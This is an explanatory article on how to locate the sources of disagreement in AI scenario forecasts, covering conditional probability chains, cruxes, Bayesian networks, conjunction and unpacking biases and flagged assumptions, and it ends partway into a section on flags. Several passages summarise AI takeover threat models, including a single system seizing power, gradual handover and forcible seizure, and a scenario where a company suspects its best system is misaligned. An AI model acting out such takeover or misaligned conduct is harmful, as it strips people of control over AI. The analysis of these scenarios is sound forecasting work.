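# Diagnosing disagreement in AI scenario forecasts through explicit reasoning and flagged assumptions

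## What people disagree about when they disagree about an AI scenario

People who forecast how artificial intelligence (AI) will develop reach very different conclusions, and the probabilities they publish do not show why. Someone who gives a 20% chance of machines that outperform every human expert by 2029 may doubt that such machines are possible so soon, or may be using a stricter definition of them than other forecasters. Methods drawn from forecasting research and the study of argument are meant to uncover the reasons. Forecasters write out the future they expect as a series of causal steps, mark which steps rest on evidence and which are guesses, and look for the steps they disagree on.

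In a podcast conversation from 27 November 2026, Dwarkesh Patel hosted Daniel Kokotajlo, of the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. According to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, they differ mainly on how likely it is that an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, will yield systems more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50% and Erdil around 20%. Patel had expected a debate but found that they agreed on much more than that gap suggests.

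Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed on what the loop would be. In Erdil's description, AI developers have a fixed pool of computing power and a roughly fixed stock of data from the world. Better AIs use that pool more efficiently to do AI research, the research yields still better AIs, and the cycle runs through many orders of magnitude before it fizzles out, so that perhaps ten years of progress happen in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence does not justify high credence in this. Kokotajlo accepted the description and laid out a sequence around it. First, companies fully automate AI research, which he thinks is slightly more likely than not to happen in 2027. Progress then speeds up, more likely than not by a lot, though he admitted some uncertainty about this step. After that, the weaknesses of current systems, such as their need for large amounts of data, disappear fairly quickly.

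According to Patel, the two also agreed that their probabilities are not hugely far apart, that society needs a sensible plan under either probability, and that antagonizing China is a mistake if superintelligence will call for a global treaty. They disagreed again on a question unrelated to dates: how well AIs that far exceed humanity in numbers and cognitive power would treat people, and how reassuring it is that today's AIs mostly seem nice.

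### The parts of a scenario

*AI 2027* is a scenario forecast, a step-by-step account of how the future could go. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that each step was the authors' best guess at what was most likely to happen next. Each step is a causal link, a claim that if one thing happens, another follows with some probability. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, breaks the outlook of many people in AI safety into three claims of this sort. AI will soon automate most of the work of building AI, the resulting feedback loop will quickly produce systems far beyond the best humans at virtually every cognitive task, and those systems will transform the world very shortly after they arrive. Williams adds that each claim combines a direction with a speed and a scale, so a reader can accept the direction and still reject the speed.

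The strength of a link is a conditional probability, the probability of one event given that another has happened. It is written P(U|C), where C is an earlier event and U is the ultimate question, the final outcome that the forecast is about. Dropping the condition can badly distort a view. When Patel introduced Kokotajlo as someone who thinks AI will likely kill everyone within a few years, Kokotajlo immediately corrected this, saying that *unless* the AI companies slow down substantially, people will probably lose control to AIs with the wrong goals in a couple of years.

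A crux is a sub-question whose answer would change someone's conclusion, and one person's crux need not be another's. Early in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. Then AI made startling progress in mathematics, including solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) argues that AI research resembles the kind of work AI had just excelled at, and moves the forecast to 2030 at the latest. Erdil had seen the same progress in mathematics, but two weeks after that essay still gave 2040 as the median date for full automation.

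Elicitation is a set procedure for getting probabilities, ranges and reasons from people, and an interview is a loose substitute for it. Erdil's spoken answer of 10–20% covered "the next three years", which run to late 2029, but Patel's summary gives the window as "before 2029". A careful procedure would fix the event and the date before anyone gave a number.

### What the final number hides

Suppose that an intelligence explosion requires automated AI research first, and write A for the event that this automation arrives in time. Then

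P(U) = P(A) × P(U|A).

Two hypothetical forecasters could both assign a 20% probability to a scenario in which AI research is automated by a certdate and progress then becomes explosive. The first thinks automation by that date is likely but doubts that it would lead to explosive progress, and assigns 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20. The second thinks automation by then is unlikely but would expect explosive progress if it happened, and assigns 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20. They would appear to agree in a survey that asked only for the overall probability. If a company then announced that it had automated its research by that date, the first would move to 25% and the second to 80%.

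Erdil's figure of roughly 20% is compatible with either pattern, because Erdil gave only one number for the whole event in that opening exchange. Erdil did call belief in the software-only loop the main difference with Kokotajlo, which suggests a low P(U|A).

People who agree can also give different numbers because they are forecasting different events. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, gives a 50% chance that AI will be *able* to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034. Alexander then gives a 50% chance that AI will *do* half of that work less than ten years after it becomes able to. The same beliefs therefore give a date of either 2034 or, very roughly, the mid-2040s, depending on which event is being forecast.

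The gap between Kokotajlo and Erdil is also a little smaller than it looks. Erdil's 20% is odds of one to four, and the bottom of Kokotajlo's range, 50%, is even odds. Erdil would move from one to the other after a single observation that is four times as likely if an explosion is coming as if it isn't. The difference is real, but it doesn't require incompatible pictures of the world.

### Kinds of disagreement

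Some disagreements come from definitions. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that people who give AI timelines are "talking about different things", and separates a system that can fully automate AI research from one that can do all digital tasks. Forecasters who mean different milestones can give different dates without contradicting each other. An easy remedy is to pick one definition, ask them again and see how much their dates still differ.

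People can disagree about values while agreeing on every probability. Two people may expect the same wave of automation and the same average gain in wealth, yet disagree on whether that gain justifies the harm to those who lose their jobs. No experiment will settle this, but they can bargain, or each can try to point out a consideration the other already cares about.

Some disagreements arise because people weigh the same evidence differently. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* describes a current example. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic from the inside and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the recent acceleration in the company's progress. Sceptics such as Ramez Naam reply that OpenAI's data show AI automating only short chunks of the research process, and that diminishing returns will cancel out much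 of the speed-up. Part of METR's evidence is not public, so outsiders have to decide how far to trust it as well as what it implies. More data, or a test whose result both sides predict in advance, would help resolve such disagreements.

Disagreements about causal structure are about which causal links exist. *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (James Tillman and Tom Davidson, Forethought, 2026) discusses one. Some of the most important advances in AI, among them the transformer (the design behind current language models), help only at large scale. If that is typical, a vast staff of automated researchers with little computing power for experiments may fail to find the next such advance, because computing power limits discovery directly and extra researchers cannot make up for a shortage of it. Someone who leaves that link out of their model will forecast a faster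 intelligence explosion from the same inputs. Two people who disagree about the link need to find out whether small experiments predict the results of large ones, and arguing over the number of automated researchers won't help them do that.

Finally, people disagree because they make different guesses about the same unknown. Alexander calls the speed of recursive self-improvement, AI's improvement of AI, one of the biggest blank spots in the model behind those dates. Nobody knows how much progress research talent and computing power produce when talent is far more plentiful than computing power. Progress "could fizzle out completely for lack of compute, or it could go vertical". Two thoughtful people may write 0.2 and 0.6 for that link, and neither could defend the exact figure very well.

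A disagreement over guesses still has consequences, since the person at 0.6 will make different bets from the person at 0.2 and may well support different laws. It differs from a substantive disagreement, in which the sides agree on terms but read evidence or a mechanism differently, and each would defend its number. The distinction helps the parties work out what would settle the disagreement. When both numbers are guesses, further debate mostly improves how they are worded, so the parties would do better to measure the quantity. In this case, Forethought notes that AI companies hold the data that would settle the question, and its researchers discuss the case for making that data public. A forecaster can help by marking how well supported the input is, which turns the guess into a flagged assumption.

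The dispute between Kokotajlo and Erdil seems to contain a good deal of this last kind. Erdil objected that the evidence is too thin for high confidence, and Kokotajlo conceded that he was uncertain about the step in question. Their remaining disagreement is partly about what probability to start from when evidence is thin. Someone who treats explosive growth as an extraordinary claim will start low, and someone who sees it as the natural result of automating research will start higher. Either could probably give reasons for their starting point, so the boundary between a guess and a defended reading is not sharp.

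### How much definitions explain

Differences in definition explain some, but not all, of the spread in AI forecasts, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the policy research organisation RAND. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) can mean, among other things, a system that does most economically valuable work, one that beats top experts at virtually every cognitive task, or one that changes the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Wording alone can shift forecasts by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence" and 2116 for "full automation of labor".

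The report distinguishes between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it has measurable effects on society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right. Yet Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk. This finding comes from a synthesis of existing work, not from an experiment that held definitions fixed and measured the remaining disagreement.

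Large language models drafted most of the report's text, and the human researchers directed, checked and revised it. The researchers describe correcting invented citations and outdated facts. One relevant error remains. The report sets two quite different standards for high-level machine intelligence, defining it in one place as machines that outperform humans at every task and in another as systems that do most professions as well as a typical human.

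Sarma and colleagues name three cruxes behind the disagreement that remains once definitions are settled. One, the capability crux, is whether existing methods will suffice for AGI given more computing power and data, or whether AGI will require fundamentally new ones. To find out, they would check whether models from training runs costing $10 billion or more can handle tasks unlike anything in their training. Rising benchmark scores would not answer the question, because both sides expect them.

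The diffusion crux is how quickly AGI-level systems would transform the economy once they exist. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, but American factories took two to four decades to get broad productivity gains from electrification. People who expect fast diffusion reply that a capable AI could help with its own deployment, which electricity could not. Current adoption figures are consistent with both fast and slow diffusion, so Sarma and colleagues think the question may be hard to resolve gradually.

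The takeoff crux is how fast capabilities would keep improving after AI matches people at key cognitive tasks. Some expect continuous improvement over years with plenty of warning, some expect years of progress within months or weeks, and others expect hardware, data or missing ideas to hold progress back for a decade or more. Kokotajlo and Erdil spent their opening exchange on this crux. The best indicator would be the share of AI research that AI performs, but it is ambiguous because a company may need more and more automation just to keep its current pace.

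A person's answer to one of the three questions need not determine their answers to the others. An "economic skeptic", in the report's terms, can expect AGI soon and still expect the economy to change slowly, so you cannot infer someone's other dates from their date for AGI.

### Sorting the arguments people actually make

Sarma and colleagues picked their cruxes by reading the literature. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tried to count disagreements instead. They used 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, from April 2018 to March 2026, in which many guests discuss the risks of AI. Language models extracted 1,943 conclusions and the premises behind them. At each stage, two models did the task independently, and a third compared their answers and made the final decision.

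The models labelled every premise as one of five types: factual (what is true now), forecast (what will be true), causal (what leads to what), definitional, or evaluative (what is desirable). They then paired optimistic and pessimistic arguments on the same topic and checked whether one person could consistently hold both conclusions. If not, they identified the incompatible premises. A conflict between premises counted as a "root" if it would remain even if the others were settled.

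One pairing compares Yann LeCun, who thinks gradual development and countermeasures will keep AI's dangers manageable, with Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible. Both consider human extinction unacceptable. The analysis traced their dispute to three underlying disagreements: whether capability will arrive gradually enough for safety work to keep pace, whether many good AIs could make a catastrophic failure recoverable, and whether the historical pattern of threat and countermeasure applies to dangers that allow no second try. Four other disagreements between them depended on the first of these.

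Common premise types will produce more clashes simply because they appear more often, so Koçak and colleagues compared each type's share of the root clashes with its share of all premises in the paired arguments. The table gives each type's percentage of root clashes, with its percentage of all premises in brackets.

| Type of clash | Existential risk | Jobs | Human relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
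| Causal | 40.1 (28.6) | 37.8 (29.0) | 42.3 (24.0) |
| Forecast | 25.7 (10.7) | 47.8 (18.9) | 10.7 (12.1) |
| Factual | 19.0 (38.6) | 7.5 (33.8) | 6.9 (34.2) |
| Evaluative | 11.1 (16.6) | 6.7 (15.8) | 33.4 (25.6)* |

*Share of all clashes, not only roots.

On existential risk and jobs, the guests disagreed mostly about mechanisms and predictions, and they disagreed about present facts or values much less than the content of their arguments would suggest. In the debate about AI companions, values and definitions came up more often than expected, but there were only 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions, and neither excess is statistically significant. Eugenia Kuyda, who builds AI companions, argues that they reduce loneliness, for example, while Andrew Huberman accepts the measurements but doubts that relief from an artificial partner is the good in question. Opposed conclusions about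 companions also contradicted each other far less often, in 26% of pairs compared with 82% for existential risk, which suggests that many of the apparent opponents were making claims about different things.

People may leave their values unsaid. To guard against this, Koçak and colleagues had the models infer unstated premises, and 42.5% of the evaluative premises in the data were inferred this way. This safeguard depends on the models guessing well. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 extracted arguments, which supports the extraction more than the later step of sorting clashes into types. An earlier months-long study by the Forecasting Research Institute, in which opposed experts discussed their views directly, also found little sign that moral conflict drives the dispute over existential risk.

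The counts are of limited use for explaining why people's probabilities differ. They measure how often each type of disagreement occurs, but not how much resolving it would change anyone's probability, so a frequent disagreement may not be a crux. The five labels also do not distinguish well-supported premises from poorly supported ones. LeCun's prediction that people will have AI assistants at least as smart as any AI that tries to manipulate them is labeled a forecast, just as a careful extrapolation from ten years of measurements would be.

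## Writing a scenario as a chain of causal links

To find the step they disagree on, two forecasters each need to write out their steps in a form that can be compared. Risk analysts already use such a form. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) defines a risk scenario as a sequence of causal steps from a hazard, such as a dangerous ability of an AI model, to a harm, such as economic damage, and allows for events that could interrupt the sequence. Social scientists have long drawn other people's causal claims as maps. Robert Axelrod did this with arguments from archival documents in *Structure of Decision*, as Koçak and colleagues note, and others have since used such maps to study corporate strategy and risks in medicine and engineering.

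### Building the chain

A forecaster begins by listing the events in the order they would happen. Suppose the scenario ends with AI systems that outperform human experts in every field by the end of 2030. A first draft might list three events: a company automates its AI research, progress speeds up greatly, and the resulting systems overtake the experts.

Lines like these often bundle several claims, so the forecaster splits them into atomic claims. An atomic claim is the smallest claim that someone could dispute on its own. If a reader could accept half of a sentence and reject the other half, the sentence needs another split. "Humans remain in the loop", a common reassurance about AI, contains at least five claims:

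- a person has a place in the chain of decisions;
- that person gets the information needed to judge the decision;
- there is time to step in before the decision takes effect;
- the person has the authority to refuse;
- a refusal changes what happens.

An officer who gets two seconds to approve each target is part of the chain but probably has no time to intervene. If each of the five claims has a 90% chance of holding given that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all five hold is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Someone who assigns 90% to the whole phrase may have considered only whether the officer is part of the chain.

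The forecaster then writes down why each event would follow from the one before. For example, progress might speed up because automated researchers run more experiments, or because they learn more from each experiment. A shortage of computing power would break the link in the first case and might leave it intact in the second. A critic who doesn't know the reason can't tell what evidence would count against the link.

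Each event also has to be checkable. "AI replaces most workers" is too vague for anyone to decide in 2030 who was right. A forecaster could instead choose a published set of tasks that each take an expert over a week, and ask whether an AI system will finish more than 80% of them without help before 2030. This question is more precise but different, because a system could finish the tasks while employers keep their staff. Scott Alexander's forecasts have the same gap between *able* and *do*. It is safer to keep the original claim in the chain and use the test as evidence for or against it.

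The conditional probabilities come last. For three events A, B and C, the chain rule of probability is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B).

Here is the example with invented numbers:

- **A:** By the end of 2028, an AI company runs its AI research without human researchers. P(A) = 0.8.
- **B:** In the year after that, AI advances as much as it did in the previous ten. P(B|A) = 0.5.
- **C:** AI systems outperform human experts in every field by the end of 2030. P(C|A and B) = 0.4.

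Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.16, so the whole path has a 16% chance, although none of its links is below 40%. B still needs an agreed measure of progress before anyone could check it. The probability for C is the hardest to judge because it assumes A and B have already happened. A forecaster who pictures today's AI systems when thinking about C will probably give too low a number.

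### Adding other routes to the same end

Sixteen percent is the probability of only one route to C. AI systems could also overtake the experts without a burst of rapid progress, or without fully automated research, so a forecast of C has to include those routes too. Suppose, for simplicity, that B cannot happen without A. The table shows the whole calculation, again with invented numbers.

| Route | Probability of the route | Chance of C on that route | Contribution |
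|---|---|---|---|
| Automated research, then rapid progress | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Automated research, no rapid progress | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| No automated research by the end of 2028 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| **Total** | **1.00** | | **0.21** |

The forecaster's probability for C is therefore 21%. If two people held these same beliefs, but one reported the 16% and the other the 21%, they would seem to disagree.

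Ruling out one route to an AI catastrophe can leave most of the risk in place. Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett asked leading researchers in AI safety and governance to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to estimate how likely various scenarios were to have been the cause. On average, the researchers gave 16% to a sudden takeover by a single superintelligence, 16% and 18% to the two other takeover scenarios they scored separately, 26% to war and misuse, and 25% to everything else. Refuting the superintelligence scenario to their satisfaction would therefore address about a sixth of their concern.

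Nobody can list every route, because the combinations multiply quickly. Convergence Analysis, a group that studies AI strategy, gives two examples. Hua and Belfield described the future of AI with five variables, each with three to six possible values, and got 486 combinations. Kilian and colleagues used 14 variables and got 15,116,544. They then surveyed experts and used a computer to pick out four clusters to write up as stories.

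*AI Scenarios 2030*, from the UK's Government Office for Science, combines six critical uncertainties in different ways to produce five narratives. The office chose the combinations through research and expert judgment, and it expects the real future to contain elements of each narrative. Unlike the routes in the table, the narratives overlap, so nobody can give them probabilities that add up to 100%. They are useful for testing whether a policy would hold up in different futures, but not for explaining why one person's probability is twice another's.

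### From a chain to a network

An event in a scenario often depends on several others, and a Bayesian network is a diagram that can show this. Each node is an event or a quantity, with arrows running into it from the nodes it directly depends on. The node carries a probability for every combination of those nodes' values. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) draws every risk scenario this way, partly to make the assumptions clear. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) gives the example of a cyberattack in stages, where the later stages can succeed only if the earlier ones did. Simpler models often treat such stages as independent. Analysts can also add new evidence to a network, such as a benchmark result or a reported incident, and see how the other probabilities should change.

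The method can require many judgments. A yes-or-no event that depends on three others needs eight conditional probabilities, and one that depends on ten others needs 1,024. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* lists this among the method's limits, along with the computation that large networks require.

*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) presents the most ambitious map of this kind for AI. It uses a literature review and talks with experts to extend Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah's diagram of the main disagreements about AI risk, and builds the result in software that accepts probabilities. One strand starts with whether a highly capable AI would be an agent with its own goals, which affects whether it would try to modify itself or design successors. Whether it could do so is a separate dispute. Both questions affect estimates of how fast AI would improve, and therefore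 of the chance of a catastrophe.

An arrow in the MTAIR map means that learning about one node should change the probability we assign to the next, whether or not the first causes the second. Human evolution, for instance, may be evidence of how suddenly intelligence can improve, but it won't cause AI to improve suddenly. Anyone using the map to choose a policy needs to know which arrows are causal, because changing an indicator that isn't also a cause won't change the outcome.

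Convergence Analysis calls the MTAIR method relatively fragile because the map has 26 parameters, each with its own underlying model, and all of them have to be right. It also doubts that a simple diagram can capture complex, unprecedented dynamics, and notes that safety engineers have moved away from cause-and-effect models towards the study of complex systems. This is a good reason to distrust a probability of catastrophe calculated from the map, but a weaker objection to using the map to locate a disagreement. Two people who both distrust that probability can still find out that they would fill in one node very differently, unless the source of their disagreement is missing from the map.

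Building such a map by hand can take weeks. *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (Meyer, 2025) describes a system that does it in minutes, using language models first to turn a written argument into a hierarchy of causal claims and then to add the probabilities. Meyer calls the extraction imperfect and its validation preliminary.

### What rival stories need to be true

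Comparing the assumptions of different stories can be useful before anyone makes numerical estimates. For example, three well-known stories describe how AI systems could take control from people. In the "brain in a box" story, a single system suddenly becomes superintelligent in a world much like today's. The other two are by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. In part 1 of *What Failure Looks Like*, people gradually hand over more of society to AI systems that pursue easily measured goals. In *Another (Outer) Alignment Failure Story*, small disasters attract attention, but people respond with patches until the systems seize control by force.

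| Story | Pressure to keep deploying AI | What the AI must be able to do | How well short-term fixes work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box | Matters little after release | Seize power starting from almost nothing | No time to try them |
| *What Failure Looks Like*, part 1 | Strong | Nothing special, since people hand over power | Partly |
| *Another (Outer) Alignment Failure Story* | Fairly strong | Seize control by force, from a position of strength | For a while |

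A slow story has to explain why people would keep deploying dangerous systems for years, so it assumes strong commercial or military pressure. It can assume less about the AI's abilities, because AI already runs much of the economy when the crisis comes. A fast story assumes almost nothing about society but a great deal about what the technology can do. Someone who believes that governments would halt deployment after the first serious accident therefore has a reason to doubt Christiano's second story, but not the brain-in-a-box story, which leaves no time for a response.

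The same exercise works on scenarios with less dramatic endings. *AI as Normal Technology* argues that society will adopt AI much more slowly than companies develop it. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes people losing influence step by step as AI replaces them, with competition between states speeding up adoption. The two first differ on whether AI will eventually favour defenders over attackers. In *AI 2027*, the limits on training new systems depend on whether the United States and China reach a deal, so two readers can accept most of it and still expect different endings.

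*Introducing Radiant, a networked forecasting tool for strategic decision-makers* presents prototype software from the forecasting platform Metaculus for drawing such maps together with forecasts. Each forecast is a node, and users draw the causal links between nodes. AI helps them word questions and suggests links they may have overlooked. Clients have tried it on job losses from AI and on military disempowerment. Metaculus also plans to add adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree settle on what evidence would change each person's mind.

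### Testing a policy with a scenario

The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, also uses step-by-step writing to test policies. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* describes the test, in which a writer tries to produce a plausible scenario where the proposed policy makes the world better. The writer keeps asking what would happen next and whether every actor is following its own incentives. Failing to produce such a scenario is a serious warning sign, while succeeding only means that the proposal has met a minimum standard.

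One of the group's examples is the proposal to retrain workers displaced by AI, as governments did after earlier waves of automation. In a scenario where AI can do all office work, those workers might move to manual jobs, or to jobs where customers want a human. The writer has to say whether there are enough such jobs, and how long automated researchers would take to solve robotics so that machines could do the manual ones too. The group also found a gap in its own draft, in which the United States and China agreed to pause AI development before much of the technology to verify a pause existed. The group added an earlier crash programme to build that technology, and changed its current policy priorities accordingly.

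Another example is legal liability for AI developers. In *AI 2027*, the leading American company suspects that its best system is misaligned, but a Chinese rival is only two months behind, and the threat of a lawsuit does little to change how the company responds. The AI Futures Project concedes that supporters of liability may have in mind a different future, such as one where criminals misuse AI and the developer is still around to be sued. If so, the dispute is largely about which future is more likely, and the two sides can look for the causal link they disagree about.

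The test has drawbacks. A story follows a single path and can't easily show which parts its author is sure of, since a line like "Then, with 38% probability, the United States nationalizes AGI" reads awkwardly in fiction. Authors can also grow more confident in a story they have written while remaining confused about parts they glossed over. To address these problems, the AI Futures Project uses outside reviewers, supplementary notes and several scenarios with different starting points. Leaders also don't always follow their incentives, and the group accepts exceptions as long as the writer explains them.

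### Details that make a story seem likelier

The growth in confidence is part of a more general problem. Adding a detail to a story can never make it more probable, yet it often makes the story seem more likely. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman tested this on 115 participants, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability of both that suspension and a Russian invasion of Poland. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events.

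In a similar test with 245 students, the estimated probability of a flood drowning more than 1,000 people somewhere in North America was 2.2%. The estimate for an earthquake in California causing such a flood was higher, at 3.1%.

Different people answered each version in these two experiments, so nobody contradicted themselves. The mention of Poland may have reminded forecasters of a danger that the other group had overlooked, in which case the mistake was the other group's low estimate of 0.14%. But a reminder can't explain errors made by people who saw both options. Tversky and Kahneman asked students about a man chosen at random from a health survey. Was he more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55? Of the students, 58% chose the second option, although everyone it describes also fits the first. When the question instead paired one man's heart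 attack with the age of a different, unrelated man, the error rate fell to 29%. So the link between age and heart attacks seems to cause much of the error, and scenarios consist of such links.

Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are together. People then anchor on the higher number. In the three-link example, a reader's estimate would be closer to the 40% for the last link than to the 16% for the whole path. Tversky and Kahneman compare this to a lawyer who guesses at a suspect's motive. The guess makes the case more coherent and persuasive, but lowers the probability that the whole account is true.

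In *Burdensome Details*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky applies this to futurists, whose detailed histories of the future can get many unsupported claims accepted along with a few strong ones. He warns that correcting the error when the two options appear side by side doesn't cure the general habit. Multiplying probabilities along a chain helps because each new detail requires multiplying by another number no greater than 1. Asking for counts also helps, since people make the error much less often when they estimate how many cases out of 100 fit each description than when they estimate probabilities.

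### Lists that make an event seem likelier

Listing the ways in which an event could happen also tends to raise its judged probability. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, explain this by proposing that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. The judged probability of a hypothesis H against an alternative A is

P(H, A) = s(H) / [s(H) + s(A)],

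where s is the support, the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for each description. A more detailed description of H brings more evidence to mind and so raises its probability. A more detailed description of A lowers it.

Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, found the effect among doctors. They gave 59 hospital doctors at Stanford the case of a young woman with abdominal pain. One group estimated the probability of two named diagnoses and of "none of the above", to which they gave 50% on average. The other group's list named three more diagnoses, and those three plus "none of the above" got 69% in total. Both lists included gastroenteritis, which the first group put at 31% and the second at 16%.

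In a second experiment, 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv each estimated the probability of one of four outcomes for a patient with a heart attack, ranging from death in hospital to survival for more than ten years. Exactly one of the four had to happen, so the probabilities should have added up to 100%, but the average estimates added up to 164%. When there were only two possible outcomes, medical students gave 78% for surviving the hospital stay and 21% for dying during it, a total of 99%.

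Survey respondents may give "AI takeover" a lower probability when asked about it directly than when the survey first lists a sudden takeover, a gradual loss of control and a military accident. Listing ways takeover might fail to happen should lower their estimates. Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to compare possibilities at a similar level of detail, and forecasters can do the same by describing good outcomes as fully as bad ones. They should also check that the probabilities of mutually exclusive routes add up to 100%.

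Unpacking doesn't always raise a probability, however. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001), in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, asked students questions such as how likely it was that Sarah, a happy eight-year-old, hates some types of pets. Without examples, the average answer across the questions was 56.2%. Adding typical examples, such as tarantulas, barely changed the average (57.3%), while atypical examples, such as horses, lowered it to 44.6%. One far-fetched item in a list of AI dangers may therefore make the whole category seem less likely, even though the category hasn't changed.

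### Chains that multiply out too low

Yudkowsky uses the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for arguments that make an event look very unlikely by listing many stages it must pass through, giving each a moderate probability and multiplying. The arithmetic is correct, but people may estimate each stage's probability without assuming that the earlier stages have happened, avoid probabilities near 100%, or leave out routes that skip a stage.

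In the three-link example, failing to suppose that the earlier stages have happened more than halves the estimate. The overall probability of B is 0.40, and that of C is 0.21. A forecaster who multiplied these by the 0.80 for A would get 0.067 instead of the correct 0.16. The mistake is easy to make because 0.40 and 0.21 are good answers to the question of how likely B and C are.

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) is a real example of such a chain. It sets a high bar, requiring AI to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043. It then lists ten conditions and gives each a probability that is meant to assume the earlier ones are met.

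| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Industry builds cheap, capable robots at scale | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
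| Wars don't derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail progress | 95% |

The product is 0.4%. The judges of the contest they wrote the essay for had given roughly 10% to 45%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that anyone who multiplies ten probabilities is almost bound to get a low number, and that the method can go wrong by missing parallel paths or using probabilities that aren't fully conditional. They think they avoided both errors because their steps are general enough to cover many kinds of AI and their estimates reflect a changed world. For instance, they assume that a world on its way to such AI would build chip factories much faster than today, but would also face higher risks of war and regulation.

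That is a serious defence, but the result is still very sensitive to a small bias at every step. If the right odds were twice as high at each of the ten steps, so that 60% became 75% and 90% became 95%, the final probability would rise about eightfold, from 0.4% to 3.3%. The order of the steps could also cause the same danger to be counted twice. War over Taiwan could stop the growth in chip production. If the 46% estimate for that growth already accounts for such a war, the later 70% should cover only worlds in which production has grown, where a crippling war is less likely. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders note that some steps might make more sense in another order, but do not work through the alternatives.

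This shows that a long chain needs an outside check, but not that 0.4% is wrong. The figure is low in large part because the definition is demanding, so a forecaster who expects brilliant but expensive AI by 2043 could agree with every row. One outside check is to estimate the probability of the final event directly and look for the reason if the two answers are far apart. According to *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a chapter of Meyer's thesis, the MTAIR team's software demonstration included an outside estimate. It combined "outside view" starting probabilities with an "inside view" based on the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI.

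### How far to split, and whether it helps

Longer chains make all of these problems worse. "A person has the authority to refuse" could break down into a written rule, a boss who respects it and a button that works. Each split adds a number that somebody has to guess, and the guesses soon become more precise than anyone's knowledge justifies. A diagram with 60 boxes can also look better supported than the paragraph it came from. It makes sense to split a claim only when different evidence bears on its parts, or when two people might accept one part and reject another.

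Splitting an estimate into components seems to improve accuracy on some problems but not others, whether or not it clarifies a disagreement. In *Judgmental Decomposition* (1994), Donald MacGregor and J. Scott Armstrong had people estimate quantities either directly or by multiplying estimates of the components. Splitting improved accuracy when the quantity was extreme and people were very uncertain about it, but it often made estimates worse on other problems.

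The great uncertainty in AI scenarios might favour splitting, but errors in a chain of probabilities can accumulate. A forecaster who avoids numbers near 100% will put most of the likely links too low. Someone who estimates a quantity, by contrast, may put one factor too high and another too low, so the errors partly cancel.

Evidence from automated forecasters suggests ways to improve accuracy that take less work. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of tournament results and other analyses, reports that 86% of the winners in an autumn 2025 tournament for forecasting bots combined several forecasts. Adjusting the bots' probabilities afterwards to correct for systematic over- or underconfidence also improved their scores on yes-or-no questions. Scenario forecasters could likewise write several causal chains for the same outcome, each divided into links at different points, and average the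 results. The adjustment for over- or underconfidence is harder to apply to scenarios, because it requires a long record of forecasts with known outcomes, and few of the events in a scenario about superintelligence have happened yet.

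## Marking which links are supported and which are guesses

There are few past scenarios to check a forecaster against, so a reader has to judge each probability by how the forecaster arrived at it, which the number alone does not show. Suppose two people both assign 0.5 to a link. One has counted similar cases and found that about half went that way, while the other has no idea and picked the middle. Both figures have the same effect on the product of the probabilities in the chain. A flag is a note beside the number that lets a reader tell these cases apart.

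### What to put in a flag

A useful flag covers the kind of support behind the link, the range of probabilities the forecaster finds plausible, and how much the conclusion depends on the link.

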